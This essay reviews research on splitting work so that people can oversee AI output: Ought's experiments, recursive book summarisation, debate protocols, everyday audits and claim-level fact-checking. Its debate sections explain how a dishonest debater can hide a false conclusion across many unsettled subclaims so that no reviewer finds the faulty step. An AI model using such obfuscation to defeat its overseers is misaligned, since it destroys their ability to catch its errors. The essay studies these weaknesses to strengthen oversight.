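The arguments were small because Ought's earlier experiments had grown too large to manage. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide between two answers about a music review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, but each question produced two more competing answers for another judge to decide between. After more than two months, one game was still unfinished and had produced 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people.

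Ought had expected players to discover good strategies as they competed, but the players mostly found tricks that suited this game. Ought also found that even skilled people sometimes misread a question or a text. If only one person judges each step, one such mistake can decide the whole game in the dishonest expert's favour, so the 2020 experiment gave every step to several judges.

Simpler tasks also took a long time when they were split up. Ought (2018) reports seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from AI research organisations and similar places. In all but one, they worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, mostly in turns of 90 seconds. One person could answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but a group that split it up needed at least one to two hours. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought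 concluded that it would be better to limit how much people could read than to limit their time, because the rush had probably made the problems needlessly hard.

Ought's programming relay, which ran from September to November 2018, also had a time limit. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. Unlike the judges of the film arguments, players could see everything the others had done, but they often didn't have time to read it.

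The players started 40 problems and solved four, in about 48 hours of work. That is around 70 minutes per problem, which should have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But some volunteers might not have solved these puzzles alone either. The players had little practice at working in a relay, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient".

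The longest relay is the most relevant to oversight. A chain of 41 people made substantial progress on one problem, but when the last player finished, the code still contained a one-line bug that gave the first digit of a number the wrong setting. The error was in plain view, but to find it in ten minutes, a player first had to understand a large program that strangers had written.

One player recalled that reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts could take up the whole turn. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to turn into a separate step, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

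### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI split the work on a much larger scale when it trained GPT-3 to summarise books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The system summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took four rounds. Trained workers wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the system learned from their choices.

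Splitting the books into pieces saved a great deal of time. A worker needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single task on one piece. The workers could therefore give the system feedback on far more books than they could have read.

Pairs of workers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best system's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, scores that people's summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the system's summaries were much worse than people's. They often read like a list of events, and they confused characters or left out the main point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that Obama had been president.

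The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries of individual pieces. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. Workers compared each summary only with the text the system had been given, and above the first level that text was made up of other summaries. A summary could therefore repeat an earlier mistake and still get full marks. If each round of summarizing has a 90% chance of keeping an important fact, the fact has a 66% chance of surviving four rounds (0.9⁴), even though a worker checking any one round would usually find nothing missing.

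In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the system was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Anyone judging the next summary, which was written from this one, would have read about a proposal and expected the new summary to include it. A main theme of the book can also be lost without a mistake at any step. For example, a growing resentment between two characters may consist of details that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

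Workers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so poor work at lower levels made the checking at higher levels less reliable. Wu and colleagues considered letting workers look up the original text when a summary seemed confused or contradictory. They decided against it because the system could take in only a little text at a time and the change would have made the workers' task harder.

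Because the summaries are built in levels, someone who doubts a fact in the final one can often trace it back to the passage it came from. The researchers didn't plant errors or measure how many the workers noticed, so the project shows where judging one piece at a time went wrong but doesn't give a catch rate.

### Comparisons with whole review

To learn whether splitting helps people find errors, researchers need to give the same work to one group in pieces and to another group whole. Ought never did this for the film arguments. It ended these experiments in late 2019 and built Elicit, an AI research tool, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. When asked in a later question-and-answer session, *AMA Ought*, who was still researching the idea outside Elicit, the staff said they were "not sure" but named a few interested researchers at other organisations.

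Few human experiments since then have made the comparison, and the closest ones also added help from an AI system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people judged the same items alone, with an AI system's two best answers, or by doing subtasks the system delegated to them.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* adapted this delegation method for 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. In the split version, Google's Gemini divided the question into subtasks and explained why each was relevant. It answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

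| | Whole question | Split by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans recognised | 89.7% | 84.9% |

Splitting arguments into steps slightly improved people's overall accuracy, but they became much less likely to be right where Gemini was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose because Gemini had answered most questions correctly, and people's accuracy on those went up by 11.5 points. This is a poor trade for oversight, since human checks are meant to catch the AI system's mistakes.

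Splitting may not have caused the drop. The researchers describe the comparison as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. People also had little left to judge independently. In one set of questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had left nothing blank. People may have accepted its suggestions, as they might have accepted a suggested answer to the whole question. An experiment that gave people the same subtasks without suggested answers could separate the effect of splitting from that of the suggestions.

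## Which errors cannot be seen in any single piece?

Reviewers can answer every question correctly and still approve work that breaks the rules. Suppose a town must hold an open tender for any contract above 50,000. It buys road repairs from one supplier through ten contracts of 45,000 each, and a different reviewer checks each contract. All ten correctly report that the price is under the limit. But the repairs cost 450,000 in total, so the town should have held an open tender.

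### A test for cross-piece errors

An error is cross-piece, rather than local, if every piece could appear, word for word, in a work without errors. No reviewer could then establish the error from one piece alone. Contract splitting is a cross-piece error because any one of the ten contracts could belong to a town that bought nothing else that year. An invented reference is a local error, since no sound report could cite a book that doesn't exist.

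Whether an error can be seen in a single piece sometimes depends on what reviewers may look up. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice and the town pays both times, each copy looks fine by itself. A reviewer who sees one copy can catch the error only by searching a register of past payments for the invoice number. The register makes this possible because it contains a little information from every other invoice.

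Contradictions between chapters are similar. If one chapter dates a flood to 2011 and another dates it to 2013, a reviewer with a reliable record of floods can find the wrong date without reading the other chapter. But if the chapters give different results for the same unpublished survey, a reviewer has to compare them to find the error, and the comparison won't show which chapter is wrong.

A warning missing from a safety manual is harder to catch, because no single page is wrong to omit it if it could have been on another page. The organiser can ask each reviewer whether their page contains the warning, and reject the manual if everyone says no. One mistaken "yes" would then hide the omission. If 200 reviewers each have a 1% chance of making that mistake, all of them answer correctly only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The organiser can easily check a "yes" by asking the reviewer to point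 to the warning. But the organiser still has to know which warning to ask about, and Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence that nobody had told them to look for.

A misleading order of true statements is the clearest example of an error that cannot be seen in any single piece. If an honest text and a misleading one contain the same sentences in different orders, any method that judges each sentence separately and ignores their order must give both texts the same verdict.

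### Finding the question that exposes the error

In the case of the ten contracts, a computer can sort the contracts by supplier and add up how much each supplier received. The error is then visible in a single piece that one person can judge. A reviewer who sees one line with the supplier's name, ten contracts, a total of 450,000 and no tender can spot the problem immediately.

The total is a reason to investigate but not proof, because ten schools might have needed unrelated repairs at different times and chosen the same builder because it was cheap. Checking the total also catches only one way of dividing a purchase, as the table shows.

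| How the town divides the 450,000 | Total that would show it |
|---|---|
| Ten contracts with one supplier | By supplier |
| Ten companies with the same owner | By owner |
| Ten departments sign one contract each | By supplier, across all departments |
| Ten unrelated firms each repair part of one road | By road |

Somebody has to think of each question first, and the second also requires a register of company owners. Once officials know that auditors add up payments by supplier, they have a reason to spread payments across several companies.

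### Bids that look honest one at a time

Economists have developed similar totals and comparisons to look for signs of bid rigging, in which firms that should be competing for a contract agree in advance who will win, and the others submit higher bids to make the tender look competitive. They calculate these statistics, called "screens", from the bids. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a paper on railway construction, builds its screens from quantities such as the mean and standard deviation of all the bids in a tender.

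The table shows one such screen for three imaginary tenders. In the second, the losing firms all bid slightly above the agreed winner, so the bids are unusually close together.

| | Bids (thousands) | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five competing firms | 90, 100, 104, 118, 128 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13.9% |
| Five firms in a cartel | 100, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 104.4 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
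| The same cartel and one honest firm | 85, 100, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 101.2 | 8.3 | 8.2% |

A bid of 104,000 appears in all three tenders, so a reviewer who saw only that bid could not tell whether it was honest.

The third row shows how one honest firm can hide the pattern. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) reports that honest bids distort the signal, so methods that use every bid in a tender classify fewer tenders correctly. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) instead uses screens for groups of firms, with data from Italy, Japan and Switzerland. In the example, six bids form 20 possible groups of three, ten of which leave out the honest firm. The analyst has to search these groups, and each extra comparison is another chance for innocent bids to look suspicious.

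Close bids can also be innocent, for instance if every firm buys the same materials at published prices. The algorithms learn from tenders in which investigators already know whether there was a cartel, so they may miss cartels that behave differently. Firms that know about the screen can spread out their false bids.

### Wikipedia articles that contradict or support one another

The earlier estimate of Wikipedia's contradictions comes from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025). One example in the paper is François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in the encyclopedia dated the title 23 years earlier. An ordinary fact-checker can stop after finding one source that supports a claim, but someone looking for contradictions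 has to keep searching and can never be certain that none remain.

In preliminary studies, the researchers found that people were good at judging whether two passages conflict but struggled to find the second passage. Their AI system searches for it and shows both passages together, so one person can judge whether they conflict. Eight experienced editors spent half an hour on one article with this system and half an hour on another with whatever search tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the system. The study was small, and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. People still had to check what the system flagged. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and the researchers confirmed inconsistencies in only 23 of those 44.

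Comparing articles is much less useful if one person has made them all agree. Zhemao, the Chinese Wikipedia hoaxer mentioned earlier, invented a large part of medieval Russian history. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) counts 206 fake entries from 2019 to 2022. *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, in the online magazine Sixth Tone, gives the same number but dates the first fabrications to 2010.

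Yifan, a fantasy novelist, discovered a Wikipedia hoax in 2022 while looking for ideas. He had found an article about a great silver mine at Kashin, supposedly worked by 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen, and followed its links to hundreds of related articles about princes, engineers and wars. Kashin is a real town, but it never had the mine. Yifan noticed that the Russian versions of these articles were shorter or did not exist, and that a footnote about medieval mining methods led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. According to Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which quotes a report by VICE, he also consulted Russian speakers and found that some of the cited books had no such pages or editions.

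Anyone who opened the paper could have caught the error in the mining footnote, so the hoax was visible in at least one piece. Its network of articles made people less likely to check, because an editor who doubted the mine could find it mentioned in articles about the princes who fought over it. Zhemao also ran at least four accounts and used them to vouch for each other. She later said she wrote most of the entries to fill gaps left by the first few.

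The evidence against the mine came from Russian articles and real books outside the network. Agreement between pieces is weak evidence when they have the same author, as they do when one AI system writes every chapter of a report.

### True statements in a misleading order

Zhemao's articles contained false statements, but a text can also mislead when every statement in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

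Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 book passages and television scripts with correct summaries. For each summary, an AI model listed the events, and an algorithm shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary as though the events had happened in the shuffled order. In the easiest cases, 80% to 90% of pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15%. Two people checked 200 of the misleading summaries and judged that at least 96% at each level of difficulty had changed the meaning, while at least 98% had left the events themselves intact.

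The table shows how well four AI fact-checkers told the correct summaries from the misleading ones. Each figure is the percent chance that the checker scores a correct summary higher than a misleading one, so guessing would get 50.

| Checker | What it judges | All cases | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Each fact separately | 50.45 | 49.65 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.63 | 56.30 |
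| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore | Each fact, then the order of events | 65.25 | 57.87 |

FactScore also used GPT-4o mini, so the first and third rows compare the same model on single facts and on whole summaries. The model did no better than guessing on single facts, as we would expect when the facts are all true. When it read the whole summary, it was still wrong about a third of the time.

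DoveScore, the researchers' own method, also checks the order of events. It compares the order in which the true events happened with the order the summary implies, and lowers the score if the two differ. Like adding up contract payments by supplier, this can reveal errors that no single piece shows. Its result was almost 15 points better than FactScore's, but only one point better than that of simply reading the whole summary, and slightly worse in the hardest cases. It also wouldn't detect a summary that misleads by leaving something out.

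GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so current systems would probably do better when they read the whole text. But a better model can't fix a method that checks only whether each fact is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) finds that true posts can still lead newer AI agents to unsupported conclusions.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the faulty step

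A person who reads a misleading summary alongside the original can see what is wrong. But in 2020 the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments in which even an expert who knows the conclusion is false can't find the mistake. They were testing debate, a method in which two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge. To keep the judge's task small, the debaters break a claim into subclaims and argue about only one at a time.

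Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems. For every problem they studied, it seemed possible to build a long argument for the wrong answer in which neither debater could find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments. The honest debater could say only that one of the steps must be wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a sound argument.

A recipe from formal logic shows how to hide the error. Suppose someone wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. They pick something that nobody present can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, such as that the steel came from a certain mill. They then make two claims:

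- The steel came from that mill.
- If the steel came from that mill, the bridge is safe.

Together these two claims imply that the bridge is safe. The bridge isn't safe, so exactly one of them must be false, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. Which one is false depends on where the steel came from. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using another unsettled fact. Each round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and anyone who looks at one of them should be more than 99% confident that it is true.

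Combining reviewers' small doubts about each step may not separate a flawed argument from a sound one. If each of 128 steps independently had a 1 in 128 chance of being false, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of being sound. But reviewers may have the same small doubts about each step of a sound argument, which would then also get 37%. The weakest-link rule does not help either, because it rejects an argument only if somebody recognises the bad step.

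Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example in their 2025 work on debate. A fast test can show that a very large number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false, but neither can tell which range contains a factor.

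By the test at the start of this section, the error in that argument is local, because the claim that a certain range contains no factor is false by itself. A reviewer with enough computing power could show this, but no such reviewer is available, so in practice the error is as invisible as one that spans several pieces. The fast test shows that something is wrong because it checks the conclusion directly, without relying on the steps.

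### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument for its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate then proceeds as follows:

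1. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
2. The prover breaks this subclaim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
3. If the new probabilities imply a different figure for the subclaim than the estimator gave before, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
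4. They repeat this until a claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict settles the last estimate.

In the argument about the bridge, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 128 steps is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so whichever it picks is almost certainly true. The estimate for that step is therefore off by less than one percentage point, and the prover gains almost nothing. The prover now loses if it can't show where the estimates are wrong, whereas under the old rules the honest side lost if it couldn't find the flaw.

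The price is that some sound arguments also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up, and if its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. The researchers' example is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 40 of 60 studies show this. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If ten were wrong and nobody knew which, each of the 40 would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly be gone, so ρ is 1 / 0.25 = 4. In a proof with 20 necessary steps, one wrong step is enough to break the proof. If nobody knew which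 step was wrong, each would have a 5% chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 1 / 0.05 = 20.

Training on fragile arguments takes many more debates. The number needed before the systems get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Five rounds would take about 1,000 debates for the drug claim and 3.2 million for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs while debate handles claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

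A dishonest prover does not benefit from an unstable argument, because the estimator can still win on average. The method therefore errs by rejecting true claims, as Ought's strictest rule did with the film reviews. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. One part of the formula for this factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

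These are mathematical results, and the researchers have not yet tested them on people or AI systems. Three researchers found an error in the main theorem's definition of stability and fixed it for the July 2026 version. The guarantee also concerns averages, so training should push the prover towards correct answers on almost all questions, but a judge can't always tell who is right in a particular debate.

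The proof also assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct. Ought's judges disagreed widely about a few hundred characters of text, so this may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the unsolved problems.

### Can a better way of splitting always reach the error?

Supporters of factored oversight can reply, with a good mathematical argument, that all these failures come from splitting the work badly. If a computer can check something in a fixed number of steps, the check can be halved repeatedly until every piece is a single step. A check of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of halving. Even adding up the ten contracts takes just nine additions, and a different person could verify each one. So if a definite procedure can detect an error, some way of splitting the work will find it.

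The organiser has to choose the procedure before knowing what the error is. Even if a suitable question exists for each error, one list of questions may not catch them all. The organiser can't check every combination of records either. A town with 1,000 contracts has 499,500 pairs, which a computer could handle, but more than 10²³ groups of ten. Adding up contracts by supplier works because somebody already suspected that the supplier mattered.

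Smaller pieces can make these errors harder to catch. GPT-4o mini could sometimes recognise a misleading summary when it judged the whole, but not when it judged the facts one by one, because that left out the order of events. No way of splitting the work will reveal evidence that is missing from it, such as the cash in suitcases that Philippine contractors allegedly paid for flood-control projects.

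Splitting is more useful after somebody has noticed a problem. Yifan had no list of questions and was only looking for material for a novel. Once he posted what he found, other editors knew whose articles to check and what to look for. They could then go one by one through nearly 300 articles that Zhemao had worked on.

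## What do non-experts catch in the output of AI systems?

Yifan found the invented silver mine while looking for something else, and users often discover AI systems' errors in the same way. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe people noticing harmful behaviour in a system they are already using, then questioning and testing it. They contrast this with paying crowd workers to do small tasks designed by an outsider, which is closer to factored oversight. Nobody gives everyday users a piece to check or tells them what to look for.

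### Errors that one user can see

A programmer named Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled Black friends in uploaded photographs as "gorillas". Google Translate turned a Persian word for "condolences" into "congratulations" in messages to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. Both errors are local, because anyone who knows the people in the photograph or speaks the two languages can confirm them from a single output. They are also offensive, which gives people a reason to tell others.

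Users can catch errors that a company's testers miss, because the users know more about what the system is describing. Shen and colleagues cite a team that had spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. After its release, users reported that it called mosques and synagogues "churches", an error that people who worship there can notice without training.

Shen and colleagues collected 15 such cases by searching the news and social media. These cases can't be used to calculate a catch rate because they leave out errors that nobody publicised. Several people who started these audits were also researchers, so the cases don't all show what untrained users can do.

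### Differences that show only in the totals

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a wide screenshot of two people on a video call. The software that cropped pictures for Twitter's previews cut out the person with darker skin, and did so again when the user swapped their positions. Thousands of people joined in with their own pictures. In one popular test, the preview showed the politician Mitch McConnell and cut out Barack Obama. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, but the preview still showed McConnell after another user swapped the ties.

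These tests were sensible, but each covered only one pair of people. A preview that leaves somebody out isn't necessarily an error, because the software often had room for only one person. The complaint was that it left out Black people at a higher rate, which a single pair can't establish.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested Twitter's cropping software on 10,000 random pairings for each comparison between groups. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the software favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points from an even split, which means it chose the white person about 54% of the time. Someone who looked at ten such pictures would expect 5.4 white faces instead of 5, and could not notice the difference.

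The number of pairings needed to detect a gap follows from the usual margin of error for a proportion near one half:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

| Test | Pairings (n) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One Twitter user's experiment | 92 | 10 points |
| Twitter's first test, for each pair of groups | 200 | 7 points |
| The smallest test with a margin of 4 points | 600 | 4 points |
| Yee and colleagues, for each pair of groups | 10,000 | 1 point |

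Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* reports that the company's first test showed no bias. A test with 200 pairings would detect a real gap of 4 points only about one time in five. The user's 92 trials even pointed the other way, towards Black people. Yee and colleagues suggest this was because the faces had a white background, against which darker skin stands out more, though they call their explanations speculative.

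Larger checks did not always support what users had inferred from the cases they saw.

| What users complained of | What a larger check or later events showed |
|---|---|
| Twitter favours white people | True, by 4 points |
| Twitter favours men | It favoured women, by 8 points |
| Twitter crops pictures to women's bodies | At most 3 in 100 crops for either gender missed the head, usually for something like a shirt number |
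| Apple Card discriminates against women | No unlawful discrimination found |
| Yelp hides good reviews of businesses that won't buy advertising | Never proven, and lawsuits failed |
| Booking.com turns the worst possible rating into 2.5 out of 10 | True |

A single user can confirm only the Booking.com complaint, by choosing the lowest option for every question and looking at the result. That complaint got little publicity, while the Yelp complaint got a lot. Shen and colleagues suggest that this was because the business owners on Yelp had their livelihoods at stake and could talk to each other on its forums, whereas Booking.com's users could communicate only through hotel reviews. The amount of publicity a complaint gets is therefore a poor guide to whether it is correct.

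Coincidence can produce a complaint like the one about Yelp. Suppose salespeople call 10,000 businesses that refuse to advertise, and 5% of all businesses lose a good review to the filter each week. About 500 of the owners they called will lose one in the week after the call. Those owners will discuss it on a forum, while the other 9,500 will have nothing to report.

The Apple Card case also began with a single comparison. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, though they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only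 one of them was named on the mortgage. The analysis doesn't show that those histories are fair to women, and the regulator calls unequal access to credit a systemic problem.

Almost everyone who complained to the regulator did so because the outcome surprised them, and they generally had good access to credit. People whom banks have often refused would have less reason to be surprised by another refusal. A crowd of complainants can therefore leave out the people a system treats worst.

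### Organised comparisons

Users can more easily find differences in what a system shows them if they look at the same thing at the same time. In September 2025, volunteers in video meetings added the same groceries from the same store to their carts on Instacart, a delivery service that offered retailers AI-based tools for testing prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one store in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the volunteer.

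None of these prices looks wrong, so a shopper who saw only one could not have known about the others. But very few people were enough to expose the difference. If the five prices were equally common, two shoppers would have seen different ones 80% of the time. Finding Twitter's gap took hundreds of comparisons because it was a small difference in how often something happened.

The volunteers' work still needed a lot of checking. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners could use data from only 193 of the 437 people who sent in prices, because others had missed items, chosen the wrong size or entered the wrong store. The researchers found no sign that age, race, gender or income explained who paid more, which fits Instacart's statement that it assigned prices at random. Instacart stopped the tests in December, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how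 much shoppers would pay* (2025).

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website for comparing an AI image generator's results, and 45 people used it for three weeks to look for bias. In a preliminary study with 11 people, one asked for "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to see what changed. All 11 found it helpful to see results side by side. They noticed more when they asked about places and jobs they knew, but only one thought of doing so on their own. The study shows that comparison helps people explore, but Deng and colleagues didn't plant any biases, so they couldn't measure what share of the problems people found.

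Comparison becomes harder when a system adapts to each user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that some harms develop over a long series of conversations, so auditors who test a copy of the system with no memory of the user will miss them. Two people from the same demographic group may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. There is then no agreed ground truth, and settling the matter by majority vote would ignore some of the people affected.

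### Checking a text claim by claim

Most of the AI output that organisations want checked is text, and an established way to divide it is to split it into single statements, find a source for each one and judge whether the source supports it. *FActScore* (2023) turned the results into a score:

score = supported statements / all statements

Under FActScore, an AI-written biography with 17 supported statements out of 20 scores 85%, while one with a single supported statement and nothing else scores 100%. The researchers acknowledge that this rewards systems for saying less. For the same reason, FActScore can't detect omissions. It also did no better than guessing on summaries that put true events in a misleading order.

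*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: there is no dispute about whether a source supports a statement, every statement matters equally, and the sources don't conflict. But Ought's judges often disagreed about whether a few quotations supported a claim. Equal weighting would count a wrong page number in the Deloitte report as much as a wrong account of the court's decision. And Wikipedia, a common source for these checks, contradicts itself on at least 3% of its facts.

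People did the checking for FActScore at first, but this was slow and expensive, so researchers soon gave the work to AI models. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, in which a model splits an answer into statements, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, searches Google and decides whether the results support it. Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 statements that crowd workers had already labelled for FActScore. SAFE's labels matched the workers' labels on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76 and the workers right in 19. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

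These figures imply that the workers labeled at most about 77% of the statements correctly (72% + 0.28 × 19%), and SAFE at most about 93%. Both percentages assume that the two were correct whenever they agreed, but nobody checked whether they had made the same mistakes. The workers had compared the statements with Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some disagreements may reflect different evidence rather than carelessness.

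The choice of source matters most for the statements that a checker rejects. A checker can fail to find support for a true statement by looking in the wrong place. *FactAlign* (2024) used a version of SAFE that searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported statements correlated at 0.93 with the original's, but its counts of unsupported statements correlated at only 0.82.

By 2026 the texts had become much longer. AI research agents now search the web and write reports, and *DeepFact* (2026) found that one report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that checking a single hard one can take hours. It concluded that people can't check every claim at scale. It also found that people with PhD-level knowledge of one branch of language-model research were often slower and made more errors when they checked a report on another branch. A crowd without that training would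 presumably find the work even harder.

Other checkers have worked far faster. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two people with master's degrees in computer science checked 20 records of an agent's work, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. They needed 10 to 20 seconds for each item, or 25 to 50 hours in all. Their agreement was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The claims may have been easier than those in *DeepFact*. These checkers also had the agent's whole record, including the web pages, and had read it before they started, while *DeepFact*'s checkers had to search the scientific literature.

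*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that sometimes failed to split a statement with several parts, then accepted the whole statement because the evidence supported one part. For example, if a sentence says that a law raised the minimum wage and cut sick pay, the model may accept both claims based on a source that only supports the one about wages.

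It is also unclear how much splitting helps the strongest models. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looks for factual errors in reviews of scientific papers by checking the premises behind each comment. On 47 errors that two people both classified as factual, it scored 69.8, while GPT-5.5 scored 67.1 by judging each comment as a whole. Guessing would score 50. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.7-point difference runs from −6.9 to +11.6, so splitting could have helped substantially or made the results worse. The human labels were also uncertain, since the same two people disagreed on 38 of the 178 comments they classified.

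### Real sources that don't contain the claim

The most useful evidence on AI-written references comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, mostly through university courses. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month checking them.

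Invented references were the expected problem, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant source for something the source did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

A reviewer who only checked whether each source existed would therefore have found a problem in about 12 of the 178 articles, although at least 119 had claims that were missing from their sources. Reading the articles wouldn't have helped much either, because most of the edits that Wiki Education removed had looked acceptable on a quick read. Like the hoaxes that Wikipedia's patrollers let through, they had the outward signs of reliability.

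The staff did not check a matching set of articles that Pangram had passed. People also cite sources that don't support their claims, so the review can't show how much more often AI systems do it. But it does show that reviewers need to see the source. A plausible sentence with a footnote to a real book could appear word for word in a sound article, so nobody can find the error from the sentence and footnote alone. If the reviewer also gets the relevant page of the book, the task contains everything needed to find the error, and most people who can read the page can catch it.

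Each task must therefore include the source. Wiki Education now requires something similar. When Pangram flags a contribution, the contributor must go through every claim and quote the source paragraph that supports it (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, July 2026 update). The contributor does the slow work of finding the passage, so the reviewer only has to compare two short texts. Wiki Education is also redesigning its peer-review exercise so that students check each other's claims against the sources.

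Ought's experiment exposed a weakness in this arrangement: the person who chooses the quotation can leave out the text around it. Reviewers should be able to open the source as well as read the quotation.

The share of students' contributions that Pangram flagged has fallen to just above 10% since Wiki Education began to intervene in the second half of 2025. Some of the fall may come from students disguising AI text better. They get an email when Pangram flags their text, and other programs can rewrite AI text to look human. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

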